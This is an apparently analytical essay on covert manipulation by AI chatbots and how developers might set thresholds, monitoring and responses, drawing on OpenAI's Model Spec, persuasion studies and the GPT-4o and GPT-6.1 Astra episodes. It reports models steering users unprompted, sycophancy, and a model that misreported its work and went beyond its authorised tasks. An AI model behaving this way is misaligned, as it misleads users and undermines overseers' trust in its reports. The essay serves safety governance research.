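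These rules fit the case well. An identifiable person intends the harm, and OpenAI can refuse the request, investigate the account and restrict it. The campaigner could still ask for a speech to a general audience and do the targeting himself, or switch to a model he can run on his own computer. Testing persuasive ability before release wouldn't stop him either, but it would help OpenAI estimate how much damage an undetected campaign could do and decide how much to spend on detection.

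### A business tells its chatbot to pressure customers

Suppose a gym tells its chatbot to stop members from cancelling by inventing a deadline for a discount and making them feel guilty. The usage policies apply to businesses as well as individuals, so the gym has broken them and OpenAI could cut off its access.

OpenAI's instructions to the model are more permissive here. The Model Spec gives businesses that build on OpenAI's models "broad latitude", because OpenAI trusts that those that restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. A business can explicitly override the default that the model should take an objective point of view. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot to sound empathetic when it refuses refunds and to keep that instruction secret, and the approved reply doesn't reveal it. That is harmless enough, but OpenAI has to decide where customer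 service becomes manipulation, somewhere between an empathetic tone and a false deadline.

Competition also gives users little protection from pressure they don't recognise. A member who believes the discount really ends tonight has no reason to look for another gym. OpenAI would therefore have to find the offence itself. The gym sends its instructions to the model through OpenAI's systems, which helps because those instructions are much clearer evidence of intent than a conversation alone.

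The case is harder if the gym only asks the chatbot to encourage members to stay, and the model invents the deadline by itself. This is quite plausible, since Gemini sometimes used manipulative cues in the Google DeepMind experiments when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to use them. OpenAI could ask the gym to word its instructions more carefully. But the gym's request was an ordinary commercial one, and other businesses that make the same request might get the same result.

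### A model steers people although nobody asked

Section 2 described a chatbot that becomes warmer after retraining and starts discouraging people from getting second opinions. Its users have asked ordinary questions, and no business has told it to behave this way. Closing a user's account would only remove one of the people it was misleading.

OpenAI could retrain the model, change the instructions it gives the model, or withdraw it. But its usage policies don't require it to do any of this, because they are conditions that OpenAI sets for its customers.

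Monitoring after release could still reveal the problem if OpenAI looks for faults in the model's replies as well as for customers who break the rules. An investigator looking for customers running an influence operation, for example, might search for linked accounts and coordinated posts, which this chatbot would not produce.

### Does the Model Spec cover the third case?

OpenAI can reply that it already forbids this behaviour. Under the heading "Don't have an agenda", it tells the model never to steer users, directly or indirectly, in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Steering can include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, and selective emphasis or omission. The rule therefore covers the adviser who leaves out one pension fund's bad year. Another rule requires the model to support users' ties to other people. OpenAI's examples of bad replies include one that encourages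 a user to rely on the chatbot instead of friends.

It is unclear whether the words "of its own" cover a model that discourages second opinions because people rewarded warm replies in training, since such a model may not have an agenda in any ordinary sense. But the Spec also contains rules on honesty and sycophancy, so OpenAI could hardly argue that the model was behaving as intended.

OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the revision added principles to strengthen people's capacity to understand, choose and act. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the revised list of risks separates failures that originate with the model from harmful instructions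 by users or developers, so OpenAI recognises that a model can cause harm without being asked to. Mowshowitz otherwise finds the new version similar to the old one, with the same red lines and much the same order of authority.

Some of the new examples concern subtly steering users. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who says they are a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless they ask for a partisan view. The model also shouldn't push a paid subscription on someone who is short of money and only needs help with coding and emails. The second example is especially relevant because OpenAI would profit from the bad advice.

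Rules like these have advantages over a trigger. OpenAI trains its models to follow them, so the rules can prevent manipulation that a trigger would only detect. They also apply to weak models as well as strong ones, and to harms of any size. Model A from section 1 would probably reach none of OpenAI's capability thresholds, but it would often break the rule against steering.

### The difference between a standard and a commitment

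The Model Spec does not settle what OpenAI would do about model A. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company describes the document as partly a target, which it usually sets between zero and three months ahead of its models' present behaviour. It gives four reasons why they fall short:

- Training may lag behind changes to the Spec.
- Training may accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it.
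- No training can cover every situation that arises in real use.
- A model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models don't fully reflect the October 2026 version either. Better wording would not solve the last three problems, so OpenAI should expect some of its models to manipulate people occasionally.

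A developer that publishes a standard tells people what counts as a failure. To make a commitment, it also has to say how much failure is too much and what it will do if a model exceeds that limit. Suppose OpenAI found that a new model obeyed the rule against steering in 97% of test scenarios, up from 95% for its predecessor. It could release the model and truthfully report progress, or it could hold the model back because a 3% failure rate was too high for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Either decision would be consistent with the Spec, which sets no limit on the failure rate.

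OpenAI's Model Spec Evals are a suitable source of evidence. They test as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples, and OpenAI reports broad improvement over time. The evals measure the percentage of scenarios in which a model complies, not how often it manipulates real users, but OpenAI could combine them with monitoring.

A commitment would also need to keep the standard fixed, at least until OpenAI had dealt with the model that failed to meet it. When training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. That is sensible for many rules, since the model's behaviour may turn out to be better. For manipulation, however, it would allow OpenAI to correct a failure by redefining it as acceptable.

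OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o gives both sides some support. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, notes that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, even though OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited this. But OpenAI then withdrew the update, although no manipulation threshold required it to, so a public standard and concern for its reputation may sometimes be enough to prompt a correction. Both would put less pressure on the company if a model steered people covertly, because fewer users would notice.

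A company can also break or abandon its commitments. xAI did both with its limit on lying, and OpenAI deleted its persuasion thresholds. But xAI's limit was a published number, so critics could show that the company had ignored it. If a developer says only that its models should never steer users, critics can point to examples of steering, but they can't show that the developer broke a promise to act.

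One part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives a model's conduct practical consequences. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with high cyberattack capability. It can meet this requirement partly with evidence that the model consistently applies human values and shows minimal signs of deception, but it can also rely on other grounds, such as effective monitoring or the model's inability to work autonomously. As Stein-Perlman reads the framework, only cyberattack capability clearly triggers the requirement. A model that misled its users but was poor at hacking would probably never face it.

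OpenAI has most of the parts of a trigger for unprompted manipulation, but they are in separate documents. It defines the behaviour in the Model Spec, gathers evidence through its tests and monitoring, and promises in the Frontier Governance Framework not to deploy a model with an unacceptable risk of severe harm. It would still have to limit how often a model may manipulate people unprompted and specify a response when a model exceeds that limit. It could do this without restoring the old persuasion category or changing how it deals with propagandists. But if the only response is one designed for severe harm, OpenAI would first have to show that a model's ordinary conversations could cause severe harm.

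## Are the harms large enough for a catastrophic-risk safeguard?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the bar this high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and it leaves many smaller harms to its other safety work. Its Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower bar. One of the examples of systemic risk in that framework is a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

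A manipulative chatbot is very unlikely to do catastrophic harm in one conversation. It would have to influence a great many people, or a few whose decisions matter a great deal. Whether it could depends on how far chatbots can change what people think and do, and how long the change lasts.

### How much influence have researchers measured?

Most of the large experiments concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group did. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and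 prompt would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of this combination's factual claims would be wrong, compared with 16% on average.

People's opinions of presidential candidates moved less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment, published in Nature by Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts. A similar experiment on a proposal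 to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts found a double-digit effect, perhaps because voters had weaker views to begin with.

AI can also persuade people better than human experts can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. When the researchers limited it to short replies at human typing speed, it did no better than the debaters. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that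 were false.

AI can influence actions as well as opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) invited people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A developer that tested only for changes of opinion could therefore miss a model that is good at getting people to act on what they already believe.

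The experiment closest to covert steering is about shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. They marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. Among people who used a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. With a chatbot told to promote those books, 61.2% did. With a chatbot also told to hide what it was doing, 40.7% did, and only 14.6% of people noticed any bias.

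### How long does it last?

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 UK experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect they measured remained over the same period. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. They also found that AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, but they could no longer detect an effect on donations about four and a half months later.

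This is reassuring about a single conversation on politics, but less so about an irreversible decision, such as selling a house, because the loss remains after the opinion has faded. Someone who asks the same model for advice every day may also be exposed to its influence again long before the previous effect wears off. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect or only sustain it.

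### How closely do the experiments resemble ordinary use?

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the model to persuade people. They also paid participants for their attention, for a median of 14 minutes in the comparison with human experts on policy questions. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, people knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. A model that steered people unprompted would do so without this warning. These differences could make its effect smaller or larger than in the experiments.

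Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary use, which found that chatbots' summaries of historical events can shift readers' political opinions even when nobody has asked the chatbot to persuade them. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the shifts were subtle and occurred even when the information was accurate. This suggests that unprompted influence is real but smaller than the headline effects in experiments where models try to persuade.

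The stakes were also low, since people lose nothing by signing a petition and very little by getting a disappointing book. They would probably check a chatbot's advice more carefully before moving their pension.

A large effect on choices also may not cause large harm. Salvi and colleagues offered people $1 in place of the book they had chosen. People the chatbot had steered were about as likely to keep their book as people who had used the search engine. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. The chatbot had changed many people's choices without making most of them feel worse off. To estimate harm, a developer therefore needs to know both how often people make the steered choice and how much worse it is.

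### The case that society can cope

Sceptics can reasonably argue that the effects of AI manipulation are too modest for a catastrophic-risk framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or that it works better than manipulation by people. Distributing a message often costs more than writing it, and people who hear competing views may be less affected by any one of them. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little evidence that people had shared the content widely.

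These points apply much more to propagandists than to a chatbot that steers its own users. The chatbot already has the audience that a propagandist would have to find. In an election, the other side can also reply, perhaps with its own AI, but when a chatbot quietly plays down a pension fund, nobody is there to argue for the fund.

Society can also warn people. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison told some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to change their minds about economics. The strongest warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, apparently mainly because people argued back more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a more general warning, that people can instruct a model to persuade, also gave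 some protection.

But most of the effect remained when DiGiuseppe and Robison warned participants. In the book experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label together made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. Warnings also make people resist good advice. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants resisted ChatGPT when it was correcting what most academic economists would consider misconceptions. And nobody can issue a specific warning until someone discovers that the model is steering people.

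The effects may also grow. In the 2025 experiments, a model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive, and differences in later training could have a larger effect.

### One adviser for very many people

People used to get bad advice from many different sources. Suppose a million people each consult a different financial adviser, and each adviser has a one in 1,000 chance of making a mistake that costs the client $100. If the mistakes are independent, the total loss will nearly always be close to $100,000. Now suppose all million people consult the same model, which has a one in 1,000 chance of having a flaw that costs each of them $100. The expected total loss is still $100,000, but they will either lose nothing or lose $100 million between them.

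Real models fall between these extremes, because a flaw rarely affects every user in the same way. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) discusses political bias and sycophancy as two causes of what it calls "manufactured consensus". Most larger models lean slightly to the left, which would push many users in the same direction. A sycophantic model would instead push each user further in the direction they already favoured, so the errors would partly cancel out in a national average while still harming individuals.

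The number of users matters less if some of them are powerful. A finance minister who wastes $1 billion by following a model's advice does as much financial damage as ten million users who lose $100 each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a sabotage experiment in which 108 people worked for half an hour on realistic tasks involving 40,000-word documents, with money at stake. AI raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. This effect is much larger than those in the political experiments, though the sample was small and the experiment measured what AI could do, not what it tends to do.

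Unlike participants in an experiment, a minister also has officials, opponents and journalists to catch mistakes. Those checks would be weaker if the officials and journalists consulted the same model. AI systems can also influence the people who oversee them, which is one reason *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes human influence as a weak link in other risks, including loss of control.

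### Adding up small losses

Small losses can add up to a large total even when no victim is powerful. The table assumes that a model has a billion users and that its steering costs some of them money each year.

| Share of users who lose money | Loss per person | Total per year | More than $1 billion? | Hundreds of billions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $100 million | No | No |
| 1 in 100 | $1,000 | $10 billion | Yes | No |
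| 1 in 100 | $20,000 | $200 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 5 | $1,000 | $200 billion | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows are much more believable than the last two. A loss of $100 million a year would be a serious consumer problem, but it is far below either threshold. A loss of $10 billion is ten times the figure in the Frontier Governance Framework, but it would consist of ten million separate losses spread over a year, so it would not be a single incident in the ordinary sense.

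The release of the flawed model could arguably count as the incident, much as a contaminated batch of medicine is one incident with many victims. This reading is fair if one identifiable flaw caused all the losses, but harder to defend if the model steered different people in different ways. OpenAI also gives the figures only as an example within a broader definition that covers any foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, so the company could choose to count gradual losses.

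A model could reach the bars for deaths more easily. If its advice led one user in 200,000 to stop a treatment and die, 5,000 people would die among a billion users. That would exceed both bars but might go unnoticed, because millions of people in a population that size die every year anyway.

The same model might also save many lives by persuading other users to see a doctor. That is a good reason not to withdraw it altogether, but it doesn't cancel the harm from steering. The same model without the fault would give the good advice and not the bad, so that is the relevant comparison.

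### OpenAI's five criteria

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Although these criteria are for capabilities and covert steering is a propensity, they are still a useful test of whether covert steering belongs in a framework for catastrophic risks.

Covert steering is a plausible cause of severe harm by OpenAI's standard, which requires only an identifiable causal pathway. For example, a model advising the officials responsible for a dam might repeatedly play down evidence of a dangerous fault. Experiments have shown that models can steer people and that people often don't notice, but none has followed the whole path to a disaster.

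Measurability is a bigger problem, because OpenAI requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Researchers can measure persuasion, but in the petition experiments its effect on opinions did not predict its effect on actions. Akbulut and colleagues also found that counts of manipulative cues did not reliably predict influence. A model's score could therefore rise without the model becoming more dangerous.

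The severity of the harm depends on who is misled. Financial losses among ordinary users would probably not reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but bad medical advice could kill thousands. A single misled official could cause losses or deaths on that scale.

An outcome is net new only if nobody could have achieved it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Advertisers and fraudsters were manipulating millions of people long before then, but none could hold a private conversation with each of a billion people. Covert steering therefore meets this test because of its scale and cost, even though the tactics are old.

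Steering mostly fails OpenAI's last criterion, which requires that people feel the harm immediately or that it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. Losses from steering would build up gradually, many of its effects on opinion fade, and a developer can retrain the model. Deaths and some political or military decisions are exceptions. Secrecy can also delay a remedy for years, but that does not make the harm impossible to fix.

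OpenAI therefore had a reasonable basis for dropping persuasion as a tracked category, at least for ordinary users. But it created its research categories for capabilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm even though they fail the criteria for tracking, and covert steering of powerful people fits that description well.

### Is the bar or the harm the problem?

The high bar makes sense for the safeguards attached to it. A loss of $100 million a year is too small to trigger them. If it triggered the same response as help with a biological weapon, developers would have to restrict many useful products, or would stop taking the response seriously.

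The single-incident test would count a power failure that cost $1 billion, but not small losses that added up to $10 billion a year. That distinction is useful for emergency planning, because a sudden disaster leaves less time to react, but it is a poor way to decide whether a developer should look for a fault in its model.

A lower tier for significant harm would deal with most of this problem. Google's tracked levels, none of which covers manipulation yet, are a precedent, since Google applies its safeguards to them in proportion to the lower risk. A manipulation tier could drop the single-incident test and use the total harm in a year:

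H = N × p × L,

where N is the number of users, p the share who suffer a loss because of steering, and L the average loss. If the tier began at $1 billion a year and the average loss was $1,000, a model with a billion users would reach it when one user in 1,000 lost money. A model with ten million users would reach it only when one in ten did. The tier would therefore be stricter for popular models, which is appropriate if the aim is to limit harm to society as a whole.

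The developer would still have to turn this into something it could measure. Suppose each of the billion users has 500 conversations a year. One loss per 1,000 users is then one loss per 500,000 conversations, which is too rare for the monitoring described in section 5 to estimate well. Steering would be more common than losses, because most attempts would probably fail or do little damage. If one steered conversation in 100 led to a loss, the model would be steering people in one conversation in 5,000. Suppose also that one conversation in 50 is about money, and that all the steering happens in those conversations. The model would then be steering people in one in 100 conversations about money, which is often enough for monitoring to estimate.

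These numbers are only illustrative, and the least reliable would be the share of steered conversations that lead to a loss. A developer could estimate that share by following up with a sample of consenting users, or by running an experiment like the one with books but with larger stakes. A rough estimate would be enough for a tier that covers significant harm, as long as the developer published it and revised it as evidence came in.

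A tier based on total losses would not work for a model that advises a few powerful people. Ten misled officials would hardly affect the average, and once their decisions had caused a measurable loss, it would be too late to prevent it. The developer would do better to keep the severe-harm standard and base the threshold on the decisions those users make with the model's help, as Anthropic partly does with its threshold for high-stakes settings.

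## What should happen when the trigger fires?

A tier for significant harm would need a proportionate response. The response also determines how sensitive the trigger can be. A developer can tolerate many false alarms if each one leads a few people to spend a week reading transcripts, but if each one stops a release, a few may be enough to make the developer raise the threshold or ignore the alarms.

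Suppose a response costs C whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents harm worth D if it is. The response is worth its cost when the chance that the alarm is real, q, satisfies

q > C / D.

An investigation that costs $100,000 and could prevent $10 million of harm is worthwhile if more than 1% of alarms are real. A delay that costs $50 million and could prevent $100 million of harm is worthwhile only if more than half are real.

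An investigation can also supply the evidence needed to justify delaying a release. Suppose 10 of every 100 alarms are real, which is enough to justify investigating every alarm but not delaying a release. If investigators confirm 90% of the real alarms and mistakenly confirm 5% of the false ones, they will confirm nine real alarms and four or five false ones. About two-thirds of the confirmed alarms are then real, which is enough to justify a delay. A developer should therefore start with the least disruptive response and move to more disruptive ones as the evidence gets stronger.

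### A ladder of responses

| Response | When it is justified | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | A test score clearly rises, or an expert tester has an unexplained concern | Days of staff time |
| Retrain and retest | Reviewers confirm that the model manipulates people | Weeks of engineering, and perhaps a less helpful model |
| Restrict high-stakes uses | The problem affects particular subjects or users, or retraining has only partly fixed it | Some people lose useful advice |
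| Delay or withdraw | Manipulation is frequent or severe, and restrictions would not contain it | Lost revenue, and users go without the improvements |
| Report to a regulator | People have come to serious harm, or other developers' models may have the same fault | Paperwork and perhaps bad publicity |

Investigators would read the flagged replies, repeat the test with a different judge, and give the old and new models the same conversations. Google has a similar step for its critical levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, which usually centres on safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold.

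Retraining works best if the developer first finds out what caused the behaviour. Otherwise it may only teach the model to avoid the tactics the judge recognises (see section 4), so the retest should use new conversations and a different judge.

Restrictions are harder to design for an adviser than for an agent. Google's suggested safeguards against misalignment include limiting what a model can do and escalating suspicious activity. Removing an agent's access to a company's passwords makes it much safer, but an adviser needs access only to the user to do harm. A developer could instead pass conversations about pensions or medicines to an earlier model that had done well on the test. The developer would have to recognise those conversations, though, and someone may mention chest pain in the middle of a chat about football.

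A developer can report to a regulator before it has tried everything else. The legal duties described in Section 2 mostly wouldn't cover a model that misleads ordinary users. Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to overall public safety, but that is a very high bar for manipulation. A voluntary report could still be useful well below that bar, because other companies train their models on similar data and may not have noticed the same fault.

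### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, overly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had generally done well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style than with sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged in the hands-on testing. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It did test for deception, but mostly to track progress. The tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users.

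OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone justified holding back the update. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together made the model more sycophantic. One change rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An investigator who tested each change separately might therefore have found nothing wrong.

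The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That was quick, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a great many people could have used the faulty version.

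The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on New York Times reporting, gives a less favourable account of how OpenAI made such decisions. It describes an internal team that warned about sycophancy in a planned update and managers who overrode the team because they prioritised engagement. If this was the April update, the warning was much clearer than OpenAI's own account suggests.

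On either account, a ladder of responses would have helped. A feeling that a model is slightly off is weak grounds for cancelling a release, but a good reason to have people read a few thousand of its replies. The user trial couldn't replace that reading, because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery.

Withdrawing a model also becomes harder once people are attached to it. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, after reports of psychotic episodes among users, but a backlash led it to restore access for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder. One man credited the model with talking him out of suicide. OpenAI retired it in February 2026, after officials had said in internal meetings that they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. A developer that delays a release avoids most of this difficulty, since nobody depends on the model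 yet.

### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it could measure them only roughly and user trials looked good. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

Later models were less sycophantic. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's figure that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds from its predecessor. It also cites research by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol fed users' possible delusions less often and did less to make them overly dependent on it. These results show that OpenAI worked on sycophancy, but not that sycophancy could stop a launch.

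GPT-5.1 gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI released it after making the promise, and its rate of deception was nearly five times that of GPT-5. That figure comes from production traffic, so OpenAI may not have known it before the release.

The clearest case in OpenAI's favour is its decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to do this, and keeping the promise meant giving up a major product launch.

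The decision is weaker evidence of how bad a result must be to stop a launch. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not identify. The deception was also about how the model described its own work, so the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a model for steering people's decisions about money or health.

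OpenAI's next steps resembled the second rung of the ladder. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to find the root cause and then train the same base model further, rewarding correct behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

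Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. The fault may be much rarer or milder in GPT-6.2, and OpenAI may have been right to release it. But OpenAI has not published a limit for this fault, so nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed.

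### A combined design

A developer could publish such a limit as part of a design with three components. A moderate level of capability would trigger an assessment, the model's measured propensity would determine how strong the safeguards had to be, and a serious case in real use would require a review regardless of test scores. Google already considers propensities in a similar way for misalignment (see section 6). The design below extends that idea to manipulation and starts at a much lower level of capability. All its numbers are illustrative.

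| Component | Indicator | Threshold | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | People who switch sides when the model is told to persuade them | 10 more in every 100 than with written material | One experiment with human participants for each major model | Test the model's propensity |
| Propensity, lower limit | Manipulation or covert steering when nobody has asked the model to persuade | 10 cases in 10,000 conversations on any one high-stakes subject | The model continues real conversations; an automated judge flags replies and two people check them | Retrain and retest; meanwhile, release to at most 1% of users and have an earlier model handle that subject |
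| Propensity, upper limit | The same | 100 cases in 10,000 | The same | Do not release the model, or withdraw it |
| Serious case | Manipulation that contributed to a death, a serious injury or a loss of over $100,000 | One confirmed case | Monitoring, complaints and reports from outsiders | Review the model within 14 days |

The capability level is deliberately easy to reach because reaching it leads only to a test. Gemini 3 Pro exceeded it on public policy and finance in the Google DeepMind experiments, and most leading chatbots probably would too. The level mainly spares developers from testing small or specialised models that could hardly influence anyone.

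The lower propensity limit is high enough to measure with 10,000 conversations. If the judge and reviewers find every case, a model whose true rate is half the limit has about a 3% chance of exceeding it in the test, and one whose true rate is twice the limit has about a 0.5% chance of passing. The developer would repeat the test for each high-stakes subject and add a separate set of conversations with vulnerable users.

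Suppose Model A from section 1, which can't finish a day's engineering alone, is about as persuasive as other chatbots. That is enough to reach the capability level, so the developer tests its propensity. The model covertly steers the user in about 1,000 of 10,000 advice conversations, ten times the upper limit, so the developer can't release it. If retraining reduces the count to 50, the developer may offer the model to 1% of users, with an earlier model handling the affected subjects. If a second round of retraining reduces the count to three, the developer can lift the restrictions once further tests confirm the result.

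Model B, which can do the work of a research team, steers the user in one advice conversation in 10,000. The test would find about one case, well below either limit, so B would need no extra safeguards against manipulation. B would still reach the AI research threshold, which this design keeps, so the developer would have to make a case that B was safe to use for research.

The serious-case rule may also catch B. Suppose B has 10 million advice conversations a day, one steered conversation in 1,000 contributes to serious harm, and the developer confirms one in 100 of those cases. B would steer 1,000 users a day, one of them would suffer serious harm, and the developer would confirm a case about every 100 days. If A reached the same number of people, it would produce about ten confirmed cases a day.

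A single case is weak evidence of the overall rate, so it should lead to a review, not automatic withdrawal. The developer can replay the real conversation with slight changes. If B steered the user in 50 of 1,000 such replays, the developer would have found a kind of conversation that its tests had missed, in which B's rate was 5%. It could then restrict B in those conversations and add them to the tests.

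The design has the same weaknesses as the evidence it relies on. Reviewers would still disagree about borderline replies, and a judge that saw only the transcript would miss advice that was true but slanted. The developer would also have to specify whether flattery counted as manipulation, because if it didn't, the GPT-4o update could have passed.

### Who decides, and who checks?

Under Google's framework, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Senior managers need to weigh a product's benefits against its risks, but they shouldn't also decide whether the trigger has fired. A safety team could count the cases and announce the result inside the company. Managers who wanted to release the model anyway would then have to overrule a recorded finding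 and publish their reasons.

Commercial pressure makes this separation important. Bloomberg observes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Competition can also weaken the rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) recalls that Anthropic once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, then softened that language in February 2026. Other pressures, such as lawsuits and the fear of scandal, encourage caution, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 without a manipulation threshold requiring it to.

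A trigger also gives a developer a reason to look less hard for problems, because it must act on what it finds. It could do this without falsifying anything, for example by running fewer test conversations. If a model steers people in one conversation in 500, a test of 10,000 conversations will almost certainly reveal it, but a test of 300 has a 55% chance of finding nothing.

One remedy is to judge the model by the highest rate the test hasn't ruled out. By the rule of three, 300 clean conversations rule out only rates above about 1%, so the model would still be at the upper limit and the developer couldn't release it. After 10,000 clean conversations, the highest remaining rate would be about 0.03%, below the lower limit. This would give the developer a reason to test more, because further testing could allow lighter safeguards.

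A developer could still choose easy conversations or a lenient judge. A regulator or an industry body could require a standard test, with a minimum number of regularly replaced conversations and fixed rules for borderline replies.

Outside evaluators could hold the conversations and run the final test. They would need access to the model before its release, enough time, and the right to publish an unfavourable result. If the developer chooses and pays them, they may worry about losing the next contract, so it would be better for someone else to appoint them. GovAI's reviewer suggests that Google follow Anthropic in specifying when outsiders will review its work. That would be a useful first step, but a reviewer who only reads a report can't discover what the developer chose not to test.

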